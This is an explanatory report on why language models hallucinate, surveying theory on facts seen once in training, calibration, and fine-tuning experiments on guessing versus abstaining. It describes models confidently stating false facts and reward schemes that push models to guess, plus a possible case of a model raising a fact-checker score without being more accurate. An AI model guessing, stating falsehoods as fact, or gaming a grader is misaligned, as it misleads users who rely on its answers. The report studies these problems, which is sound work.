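# Why language models still hallucinate after preference fine-tuning, and how rare failures are measured

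## What is a hallucination, and what does it mean for a case to be rare?

Large language models are the computer programs that produce text for chatbots such as ChatGPT. They write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

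Someone who asked only once would have received a date in the right format, with no sign that it was a guess or that asking again would produce a different one.

### Errors about the world and errors about a text

A model can also misstate a text that the user has just supplied. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives examples of both this kind of error and errors about the world. In the first, a user asks for a summary of a paragraph about a friend named Hill, and the model writes about Lucas. In the second, a user asks who the mother of Afonso II of Portugal was, and the model names Urraca of Castile instead of Dulce of Barcelona. Anyone can catch the first mistake by comparing the summary with the paragraph. Catching the second requires an outside source, and the user presumably did not know the answer. Hallucination here means an error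 about the world, like the one about Afonso's mother.

Older work makes a similar distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the user's prompt. For example, when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the word was in the question. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or external reality.

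Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests from Meta, counts a statement as a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is false, since Paris had held the Games by then, but it matches the training data, so *HalluLens* calls it a failure of factuality and not a hallucination. *HalluLens* separates the two because a model can hallucinate less by declining to answer when unsure, without gaining any knowledge, whereas an out-of-date model needs new information. This definition is hard to apply to commercial models because outsiders can seldom inspect their training data, so *HalluLens* draws questions from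 Wikipedia and assumes that most advanced models have trained on it.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition affects what a test measures. An invented birthday is a hallucination under all of the definitions, but they give different results for facts that have changed and for falsehoods in the training data. In those cases, the standard in this report is whether the statement is true.

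### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

Grammatically, the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" should be followed by a date. If a model has no other information about the birthday, it spreads its probability over many dates, and the software picks one of them and may well pick a different one on the next attempt. The procedure is the same for a birthday that the model reproduces reliably, but nearly all the probability is on one date.

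Developers shape these probabilities in stages. In pretraining, they run the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust it to give more probability to the word that actually came next. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion post to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, notes that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The result is a base model, which continues documents. It has learned a great deal about the world, but when given a question, it may continue with a second question, as if the text were an exam paper.

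Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to imitate example responses, often written by people. This makes the model much more likely to follow a question with an answer than with another question. The examples also set the style of its responses, including how often they include a statement such as "I don't know".

In the next stage, preference fine-tuning, judges choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. The judges may be people or other AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts what the judges will prefer, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Both methods usually keep the new model close to the reference model,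 which is the model as it was before this stage. Because the judges compare whole responses, training can make a wrong date more likely when it appears in an otherwise helpful paragraph. All the stages after pretraining are together called post-training.

### Abstention and calibration

A model that lacks an answer can abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". A response to a factual question can therefore be correct, wrong or an abstention. OpenAI reports the rates of all three for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%.

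The accuracy of gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini is nearly equal, but o4-mini's error rate, meaning wrong answers as a share of all questions asked, is almost three times as high. Counting only the questions each model attempted narrows the gap, with gpt-5-thinking-mini wrong on 26 of every 48 (54%) and o4-mini wrong on 76%. Some published "hallucination rates" are shares of all questions and others are shares of attempted questions, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which denominator was used.

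Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The model may state its confidence, or researchers may compute it from the model's word probabilities. If a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence in each, it is well calibrated at that level if 80 are right and overconfident if only 55 are. Good calibration does not prevent hallucination by itself. A model that assigns equal probability to 365 possible birthdays can be perfectly calibrated, but if it then names a date, it will be wrong 364 times in 365. Calibrated confidence is useful for deciding when the model should abstain.

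Base models tend to be well calibrated, and post-training tends to make them less so. In OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, confidence matched accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely after it. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five small open models before and after post-training. In Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 2 percentage points to 26.

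### Rare facts, rare prompts and rare outputs

The word "rare" can describe a fact, a prompt or an output.

A rare fact is one that appears only a few times in the pretraining data, perhaps once. Einstein's birthday appears on many web pages, while a private person's may appear in a single obituary. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the knowledge in training text as steeply skewed, with most of it appearing infrequently. *Beyond Questions* (2026) estimates an entity's popularity by the number of statements about it in Wikidata, a public database. In its random sample, 62% of entities had fewer than 20 statements and only the top 5% had 50 or more.

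A rare prompt is a kind of input that seldom or never occurs in the fine-tuning data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the question of which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead, may be unlikely in training data even though it calls for common knowledge. A request for the capital of France written in Morse code might be a clearer example, since the riddle is old and surely appears in web text. The capital is a very common fact, but few sets of example conversations include many requests like this. The birthday question is the reverse case. Fine-tuning data contain plenty of questions in that form, so an ordinary prompt can ask for a very rare fact.

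A rare output is a response that a model is unlikely to give to a particular prompt. Suppose a model names Canberra as Australia's capital 9,999 times in 10,000 and Sydney once. The question and the fact are common, and only the wrong answer is rare. A tester who asks a hundred times will probably never see the wrong answer, but a service that handles the question a million times would give it about a hundred times.

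Even when a fact is rare, a hallucination about it is often the model's most probable output. Huang and colleagues took the wrong answers to which post-trained models had assigned at least 95% confidence and sampled ten new responses to each question. In 68% of cases, the model kept returning the same false name. In the birthday trial, the model was very likely to give a wrong date, although each particular date was fairly improbable.

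### What preference fine-tuning leaves behind

Preference fine-tuning reduces hallucination in many settings. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier studies in which RLHF, DPO, and a variant of RLHF with AI judges all reduced it, including errors about conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The puzzle is why the same training helps so much less with facts like a birthday mentioned in only one obituary.

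Newer models still hallucinate. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example from November 2025, when GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek were asked what PGGB stands for. Each gave a different wrong answer. Models from the same makers have little trouble with country capitals, which training text repeats constantly. Learning theory gives a reason to expect this difference, because it sets a lower limit on a base model's errors about facts that appear only once in its training text.

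Tests that sort questions by popularity mostly find the same pattern, with more errors on less popular topics. Bang and colleagues ranked Wikipedia pages by how central they are in the network of links. When GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet attempted an answer, they were wrong more often on the obscure pages. Llama 3.1 405B's error rate was fairly even, but Llama models also abstained more often on the hardest questions, so part of the difficulty shows up as abstentions instead of errors.

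A model may have stored a rare fact even if it fails to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave each model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears and checked whether it could complete the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 did so for 95% to 98% of the facts. They then asked plain questions about each fact, in two phrasings and in both directions (who played at this club, and where did this band play), and required the model to get all four right. Without extra reasoning steps before the answer, the strongest models failed on 25% to 33% of the facts. Success rates for popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points on the first test, but often by more than 25 on the second. All of these facts appear on Wikipedia, so the result may not apply to facts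 that appeared once in a local newspaper.

The most troubling evidence about post-training comes from Huang and colleagues. On 22,267 factual questions, wrong answers with at least 95% confidence were 10 to 35 times as numerous after post-training as before, and they peaked among subjects with 10 to 10,000 Wikipedia views a month. The exact multiples are uncertain, because the paper reports a 35-fold increase for one model, Qwen3-8B, in one table and a 10-fold increase in another. All five models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, but confident errors increased in every one. The share of correct answers fell in every model too, by roughly 8 to 11 percentage points, which seems to conflict with the claim that post-training lowers hallucination overall. Some of that fall may be abstention, because the scoring counted a response as correct only if it contained the right name.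 Still, the results suggest that the improvement on popular myths is a poor guide to accuracy on obscure names.

Rarity does not explain every error. In *Beyond Questions*, the effect of popularity varied between models. For DeepSeek V3.2, the share of correct statements rose from 37% for the least popular entities to only 48% for the most popular. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) identifies a class of hallucination that occurs mainly on popular subjects. False answers of all classes made up at least 94% of responses about its least popular subjects and 48% about its most popular.

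## Why do models get rare facts wrong before any fine-tuning?

Many facts appear only once in pretraining text. The explanation of why this produces errors starts with the problem of estimating the probability of something that has not yet appeared in the data, which statisticians studied before language models existed.

### Estimating what the data left out

Suppose a collection of text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Many repeat the birthdays of Einstein and other celebrities, but 200 are about people whose birthdays appear only once. In statistics, the missing mass is the probability that one more statement from the same kinds of source would be about someone new. Alan Turing's estimate of it, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the share of samples that occur exactly once. Here that is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%.

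The estimate works because any statement in the collection can stand in for the next one. If we remove one at random, there is a 20% chance that it is one of the 200 about a person whom none of the other 999 mention. This reasoning doesn't depend on how fame is distributed. The supplement to the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues includes a guarantee of the estimate's accuracy. With a million independent samples, the estimate has a 99% chance of being within about 0.6 percentage points of the true missing mass.

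The 20% is a share of statements, and the share of people is probably much higher. A few celebrities could account for most of the other 800 statements, so the 200 people mentioned only once might be a majority of the people in the collection.

### From missing facts to false statements

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) connected missing mass to hallucination. Its result concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. One of its examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Birthdays are also arbitrary. By contrast, 572 < 120,523 follows from a rule, so a model that has learned the rule can judge pairs of numbers it never saw in training.

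Suppose the missing mass is 20%. A model whose probabilities match the text has to give about 20% of its probability to statements that were not in its training data. It has no way of telling which of these are true, and the false ones are far more numerous (364 for every true birthday). Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to falsehoods. Leaving out terms that become small when the training set is large and falsehoods far outnumber truths, the result is:

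hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration

Calibration here concerns how often a model produces a statement, which is different from its confidence in an answer. If a calibrated model generates each statement in a group with a probability of one in a million, then on average each should make up one in a million of the statements in natural text.

The proof assumes that the training data contain only true statements, with at most one fact per document. It also assumes that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. That assumption would fail for someone who eats the same lunch every day, because a model could learn the habit and guess correctly. The proof doesn't depend on the model's architecture, so a better network design would not remove the limit.

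Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this relationship under controlled conditions. They took true statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often each statement appeared in the training data. They trained simple models that generate each word based only on the word before it. As the share of statements that appeared only once went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate (the share of generated statements that were false) rose from about 0% to about 50%. This smaller rise is consistent with the inequality, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose too.

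They also fine-tuned transformers, the type of network used in modern chatbots, on biographical text. To miscalibrate the models on purpose, they repeated as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations they tried. The result supports the idea that making a model less calibrated can reduce its errors, although fine-tuning on a small, artificial set of facts is very different from pretraining on the web.

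### Generating an answer is harder than checking one

Kalai and Vempala's result did not cover prompts or abstentions. Kalai and colleagues later derived a more general result by comparing the task of generating a valid response with that of recognising one.

In a test that Kalai and colleagues call the Is-It-Valid problem, the test-taker labels responses as valid or invalid. Half of the responses come from the training distribution and are therefore valid. The other half are errors, picked at random from all plausible errors with equal probability.

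Any language model can be used as a classifier for the test, because it assigns a probability to every response. The classifier labels a response valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and invalid otherwise. This threshold is the probability each error would get if a model spread all its probability evenly over the errors.

The theorem relates the two tasks:

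err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that a response generated by the model is an error.
- **err_iiv** is the share of test items that the model labels wrongly.
- **|V|** and **|E|** are the numbers of valid responses and plausible errors. When there are many prompts, |V| is the largest number of valid responses to any one prompt, and |E| is the smallest number of errors.
- **δ** measures miscalibration. Add up the model's probabilities for all the responses above the threshold, then add up the probabilities of the same responses in the training distribution. δ is the difference between the totals, ignoring its sign.

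The proof considers the two ways of mislabelling an item. One is to label an error valid, which the rule does when the model gives the error a probability above 1/|E|. The error adds that probability to err. It adds only 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv, because errors share half of the test equally, so it adds more than twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The model may also give a valid response too little probability, so that the rule labels it invalid. Suppose such responses make up 10% of the training distribution. They are then 5% of the test, because only half of the test comes from that distribution. The model must also put 10% of its probability, give or take δ, on responses below the threshold. Valid responses account for very little of this, at most |V|/|E|, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be on errors. Adding the two parts gives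 the theorem.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave too much total probability to the responses above the threshold, scaling down all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, and training should make an adjustment that simple.

For a birthday question there are two valid responses, the correct date and "I don't know", and 364 errors. The threshold is therefore 1/364, or about 0.27%. If err_iiv is 0.10 and δ is 0.01, then:

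err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 2/364 − 0.01 ≈ 0.18

The model gives a wrong date in at least 18% of its responses.

If 20% of the questions concern people missing from the training data, nothing in the data favours the right date for those people, so the model labels half of those test items wrongly on average. If it labels everything else correctly, it is wrong on 10% of the whole test, which is an err_iiv of 0.10. Doubling this gives the missing mass, 20%.

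Kalai and colleagues thus extend the earlier result to cover prompts and abstentions. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A correction for sample size lowers this bound by (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The correction is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for 100 million, so the guarantee is useful only for very large training sets.

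The limit is also close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a procedure that memorises every answer in the training data. For a question it has never seen answered, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks a date at random. It is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is almost exactly the share of facts seen only once.

### What the theorem does not show

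The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", though it would be badly calibrated.

The extreme case is a model that answers "I don't know" to every birthday question. It makes no errors, so the right-hand side of the inequality must be zero or less. Suppose 5% of responses in the training distribution are "I don't know". The model gives every correct date a probability of zero, so it labels them all invalid, and err_iiv is 0.475. It gives "I don't know" a probability of 1, compared with 0.05 in the training distribution, so δ is 0.95. Subtracting δ cancels the 0.95 from doubling err_iiv, and the lower limit is slightly below zero.

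Adding more abstentions to the training text would not solve the problem. People write "I don't know" when they lack an answer, which has little to do with what is missing from a model's training data. A calibrated model abstains as often as people do in that text, and it still has to produce an answer the rest of the time.

Post-training can push the error rate below the limit because it does not have to preserve calibration. A model that makes no errors on arbitrary facts must be miscalibrated, but miscalibration does not by itself prevent errors. Huang and colleagues' small open models were miscalibrated and still made many. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training does not teach models to abstain on obscure birthdays partly because common tests reward guessing.

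The size of the effect in real models is also unknown. The 20% in the birthday example is an illustration, and so is Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that half of all posts about people's lunches might appear only once. They note that developers remove duplicates from training text, which presumably increases the share of facts seen once. The theorem assumes that users ask about things in the same proportions as they appear in the training text. If users ask about obscure people more often than that, the error rate should be higher.

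### Missing facts and facts that models fail to recall

In 2023, Kandpal et al. and Mallen et al. showed that language models struggle with rare facts. According to Calderon et al., researchers usually took this to mean that models had too little capacity to store those facts. Badhe et al. write in their survey that learning a rare fact can take disproportionately more data than learning a common one.

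The survey also gives reasons for these errors besides the number of facts seen only once. Each mention of a fact in the training text adjusts the model slightly, so a rare fact produces few adjustments, and later training on common material can overwrite them. Predicting something generic may also improve the model's average score more than learning a rare name would. For example, it may predict that a person born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant. These mechanisms could also cause errors on facts that appear five or fifty times, which the theorem about facts seen once does not cover.

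Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that capacity matters mostly for small models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. As the models grew, the share of facts they had stored but could not recall rose to as much as 40% when they answered without reasoning first.

In Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, the gap in storage between popular and rare facts was only 5 percentage points. Among the facts it had stored, the model recalled 84.6% of those from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 63.3% of those from the least-visited fifth.

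However, the scoring exaggerates the contrast between storage and recall. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it passed all four questions, which magnifies small differences. If a model answered 96% of questions correctly for popular facts and 89% for rare ones, and the questions were independent, it would pass all four for about 85% of popular facts and 63% of rare ones. Calderon and colleagues found almost exactly these rates. The four questions are surely not independent, because they are about the same fact, so the true gap per question is probably between 7 and 21 percentage points.

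The effect of reasoning is better evidence that the models had stored the facts. When models designed for reasoning could work through a question before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. None of the questions needed several steps of deduction, so reasoning most likely helped the models retrieve facts they had stored. It also helped most with rare facts. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall by 20 percentage points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones.

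These findings are compatible with the theorem, which concerns the probabilities a model assigns to responses, not what it has stored. A model that can complete a Wikipedia passage but answers a plain question wrongly still fails to separate valid responses from errors. But facts on Wikipedia probably appear in many other places, so the share of facts seen once is unlikely to account for these failures. The commercial models had also been through post-training, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty existed before it.

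### Errors about well-attested facts

Invented references to books, articles and court judgments are the hardest hallucinations to explain by rarity. Authors publicise their work, so a title usually appears on personal pages, in CVs and in several indexes. Few titles should appear only once, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala mention a $5,000 fine for lawyers who submitted research containing invented cases. When Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title.

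The theorem sets a minimum for errors, so any errors above that minimum need another explanation. Kalai and colleagues attribute them to poor models, meaning models whose design cannot represent a distinction or whose training has failed to find a good fit. Such a model does badly on the Is-It-Valid test even when the training data contain everything it needs.

They illustrate this with an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both sentences end in "out of", so the model must make the same prediction for both. If the sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

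Some errors come from the limitations of modern models. DeepSeek-V3 probably miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK because models process that word in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is less reliable for references than a database of titles built from the same training data. They also attribute errors to falsehoods in the training text, prompts unlike anything in it, and problems that are too hard to compute.

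This explanation is weaker than the one for birthdays. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, researchers can in principle count the facts that appear once in the training data and predict the minimum error rate before testing the model. The paper offers no comparable measurement for references, so attributing those errors to a poor model explains little beyond the fact that the model makes them.

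*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific cause: a common association can override the correct one. In its example, a prompt describes a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and asks whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. A model may choose Einstein despite the word "not" because so much text connects him with special relativity.

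Hu and colleagues' mathematical model treats the answer as a choice between the correct association and a shortcut, each weighted by its frequency in pretraining. If the shortcut is common enough, the language model follows it. The proof assumes that nothing else in the prompt changes the relative weight of the two, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Hu and colleagues present this assumption as a simplification, so the case for their explanation rests mainly on their experiments.

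One study used 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, plus one fact that ruled one of them out. The study tested four families of models, each at two levels of reasoning. When the models saw only the two names and the description, they chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases. When the prompt also included profiles of both scientists, the error rate was at most 3.4%, and six of the eight configurations made no errors.

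Hu and colleagues also asked about the decisive facts separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its lower level of reasoning, answered both separate questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those pairs. These mistakes made up 61% of all its errors. In every configuration, the model had failed both separate questions in no more than 5.5% of its errors. As with the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues found, most of these errors therefore did not come from complete ignorance.

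A second set of 500 questions covered everyday decisions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Some models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Error rates ranged from 3.6% to 36.4%. Hu and colleagues count these answers as hallucinations because the model follows a misleading association. Most of them fall outside the definition used here because a bad recommendation is not a false statement of fact.

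Frequency is a much less certain cause of the errors about scientists. Hu and colleagues found that all eight configurations were wrong less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models simply preferred names that are common in their training data. They measured fame by the traffic, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. GPT-5.2 at its higher level of reasoning was wrong in 8.2% of the cases where the wrong scientist was more famous and 13.5% of the others. They conclude that the shortcut must lie in more specific associations, such as between a scientist and a particular award. Testing that would require counting those associations in the pretraining data, which the models' developers have not made public.

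## How does fine-tuning teach a model to answer questions it cannot answer?

A model that never stored a person's birthday cannot learn it from fine-tuning examples about other people. But fine-tuning does affect whether the model responds to a question about that birthday with a date or with "I don't know". It can teach a model to make up dates even if every example response is true.

Suppose the examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) include a biography of a minor nineteenth-century botanist, written by someone who looked up the facts. The base model doesn't know where she was born, but training still raises the probability it gives to the name of the town. Memorising her birthplace would take many repetitions. It is much easier for the model to learn that biographies state a birthplace confidently, so it does the same for other obscure people whose birthplaces it doesn't know.

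### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this idea into a precise prediction. It concerns unfamiliar queries, which look like ordinary questions but need knowledge the pretrained model lacks. Training reduces the model's loss, a measure of how badly its predictions fit the examples. On familiar examples, the model can reduce the loss by using associations between questions and answers that it formed in pretraining. On unfamiliar examples it has no such associations, so the easiest improvement is to find one distribution of responses that fits all of them as well as possible:

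P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, L is the loss, and sᵢ is the target response (or, in reinforcement learning, the reward function) for example i. P is the same for every question. Kang and colleagues call P an intelligent "blind guess" and predict that the model will fall back on it whenever a query is unfamiliar.

In SFT, the blind guess is the mix of responses in the unfamiliar examples. Suppose there are a hundred unfamiliar multiple-choice questions, half with the answer B and half with the answer C. A model that spreads its probability evenly over A, B, C and D has a loss of ln 4 (about 1.39) per question. If it splits its probability evenly between B and C, the loss falls to ln 2 (about 0.69), although the model has learned nothing about any of the questions. For the birthdays of obscure people, the blind guess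 is a spread of plausible dates if the example responses give dates, and "I don't know" if that is the response in the examples.

Kang and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning the model, they measured how unfamiliar each question was to it. For MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they used the probability the pretrained model gave to the correct letter. For TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, they sampled 12 answers to each question and classed a question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong.

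In one experiment, two models were fine-tuned on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. In the first model's training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second model's, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were all B or C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, while the second model's approached 50% for B and 50% for C.

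On TriviaQA, a model trained only on correct answers gave wrong answers more often as questions became less familiar. When Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model abstained more often as questions became less familiar. They also trained a control model with the same number of "I don't know" responses assigned to questions at random, and its responses did not vary with how unfamiliar the question was. Examples of abstention therefore help only if they are attached to questions that the model being trained cannot answer.

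The experiments used one fairly small model and LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. This probably makes it harder to memorise individual facts and so favours the blind guess. Kang and colleagues also note that their account covers only entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar.

### Rewards for guessing and abstaining

In reinforcement learning, the blind guess is whatever behaviour earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues compared two reward schemes. Both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, but abstaining earned −3 in one and 0 in the other.

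A random guess on a four-option question is right one time in four, so its average reward is:

¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−3) = −1.75

Both models earned 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one, but one also lost 3 points for abstaining, while the other lost nothing. An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 3(1 − p) points on average. If abstaining earns −3, even an answer with a one-in-a-thousand chance is better, because it earns −2.995 on average. If abstaining earns 0, the model should answer only when p is above 60%. As questions became less familiar, the model that lost 3 points for abstaining increasingly guessed, and the other increasingly abstained. The same happened on TriviaQA, where a guess is much less likely to be right.

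These models already abstained often before reinforcement learning began, because Kang and colleagues had first fine-tuned them to choose the "abstain" option half the time on MMLU and to say "I don't know" 40% of the time on TriviaQA. The rewards then determined when the models abstained, but a model that almost never abstains would receive the reward for abstaining too rarely to learn much from it.

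A reward model can also make blind guesses. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Half of the training responses to familiar questions were correct. When all the training responses to unfamiliar questions were correct, the reward model's predictions for unfamiliar test questions moved towards 1, whether or not the test response was correct. When they were all incorrect, its predictions moved towards 0. A reward model whose predictions move towards 1 on unfamiliar questions would encourage a language model to make up facts, because neither model can detect that the facts are false.

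To avoid this, Kang and colleagues trained what they call a conservative reward model, which gives low scores to claims it cannot judge. They had Llama 2 7B write short biographies and plot summaries, used an automatic fact-checker to label each claim, and trained the reward model on the labeled claims. The reward model was also built on Llama 2 7B, so the examples unfamiliar to it were mostly ones where the model writing the text had also lacked the facts and made mistakes. Most of these examples therefore had low scores. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on text by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. This text may have included true claims that Llama 2 could not verify.

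Supervised fine-tuning alone produced biographies in which 47% of the facts were true. Reinforcement learning with the standard reward model raised this to 53%, and the conservative one raised it to 64%. For plot summaries, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. The two reward models led to about the same number of true facts, so most of the difference in accuracy came from leaving out false ones. However, the fact-checker that labelled the training data also scored the final results, so the model may have learned to raise its score in ways other than being more accurate.

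### Learning new facts and losing old ones

In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that training a model on facts it doesn't know would encourage it to hallucinate. For controlled evidence of this, later papers cite *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). If fine-tuning continues for long enough, the model memorises the unfamiliar facts.

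Gekhman and colleagues tested PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, on questions built from Wikidata, such as who founded a company or where a place is. They asked each question 170 times, using ten different sets of example questions in the prompt. They classed a fact as "unknown" if the model never gave the right answer (36% of facts). A fact was "highly known" if the model's most probable answer was right every time (24%), "maybe known" if that answer was right only some of the time (23%), and "weakly known" if the right answer appeared only when less probable answers were sampled (17%).

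They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that were not in the training data. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had memorised all the examples, and the unknown ones had clearly reduced its test accuracy.

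A simple equation fits the results well, explaining 86% of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ size of training set) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ size of training set)

Some of the lost answers were to questions the base model had answered reliably. Accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% at its early peak to 55.8% after 50 passes through a training set of only unknown facts. Another model trained for just as long on highly known facts scored 98.4%, so long training alone did not cause the loss. Few developers would fine-tune for 50 passes, though, and stopping at the peak avoided most of the damage. Gekhman and colleagues caution that stopping early may work less well when a model is learning many tasks that peak at different times.

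They also changed the answers to the unknown examples to "I don't know" in a training set that was half known and half unknown. At the early peak, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It was right on about 36% of all questions and wrong on 22%, compared with 43% and 57% for the model trained on the original answers. Relabelling removed more than half of the errors but also some correct answers. It also prevented long training from reducing accuracy on attempted questions, which was still 61.8% after 50 passes.

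In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) treat the lost answers as a case of forgetting. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other highly known facts. Accuracy reached 93% within the first two passes through the training data, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model memorised the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

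Their remedy is self-distillation. They first train the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learns the question format, and save a copy. They then train it on all the facts, adding a penalty whenever its word probabilities move away from the saved copy's. Accuracy on held-out facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as without the penalty. Penalising changes to the model's parameters worked much less well. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, lost 11 to 12 points under ordinary SFT and 2 to 3 with self-distillation.

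The loss was greater for facts the model knew less firmly. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost about 21 points on maybe-known facts. Leaving the unknown examples out of training hurt accuracy on weakly known facts. That accuracy was about 15% to 17% before fine-tuning, fell to about 5% when the model trained only on highly known facts, and stayed near 14% when it trained on the full mixture. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easy facts may make the hardest ones less accessible. If rare facts are usually weakly known, training a model only on what it knows best could make it worse at recalling them.

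The effect was smaller on ordinary training data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses. Accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below its peak, but only 2.6 points below the base model's accuracy. With self-distillation, it ended 3.1 points above the base model's.

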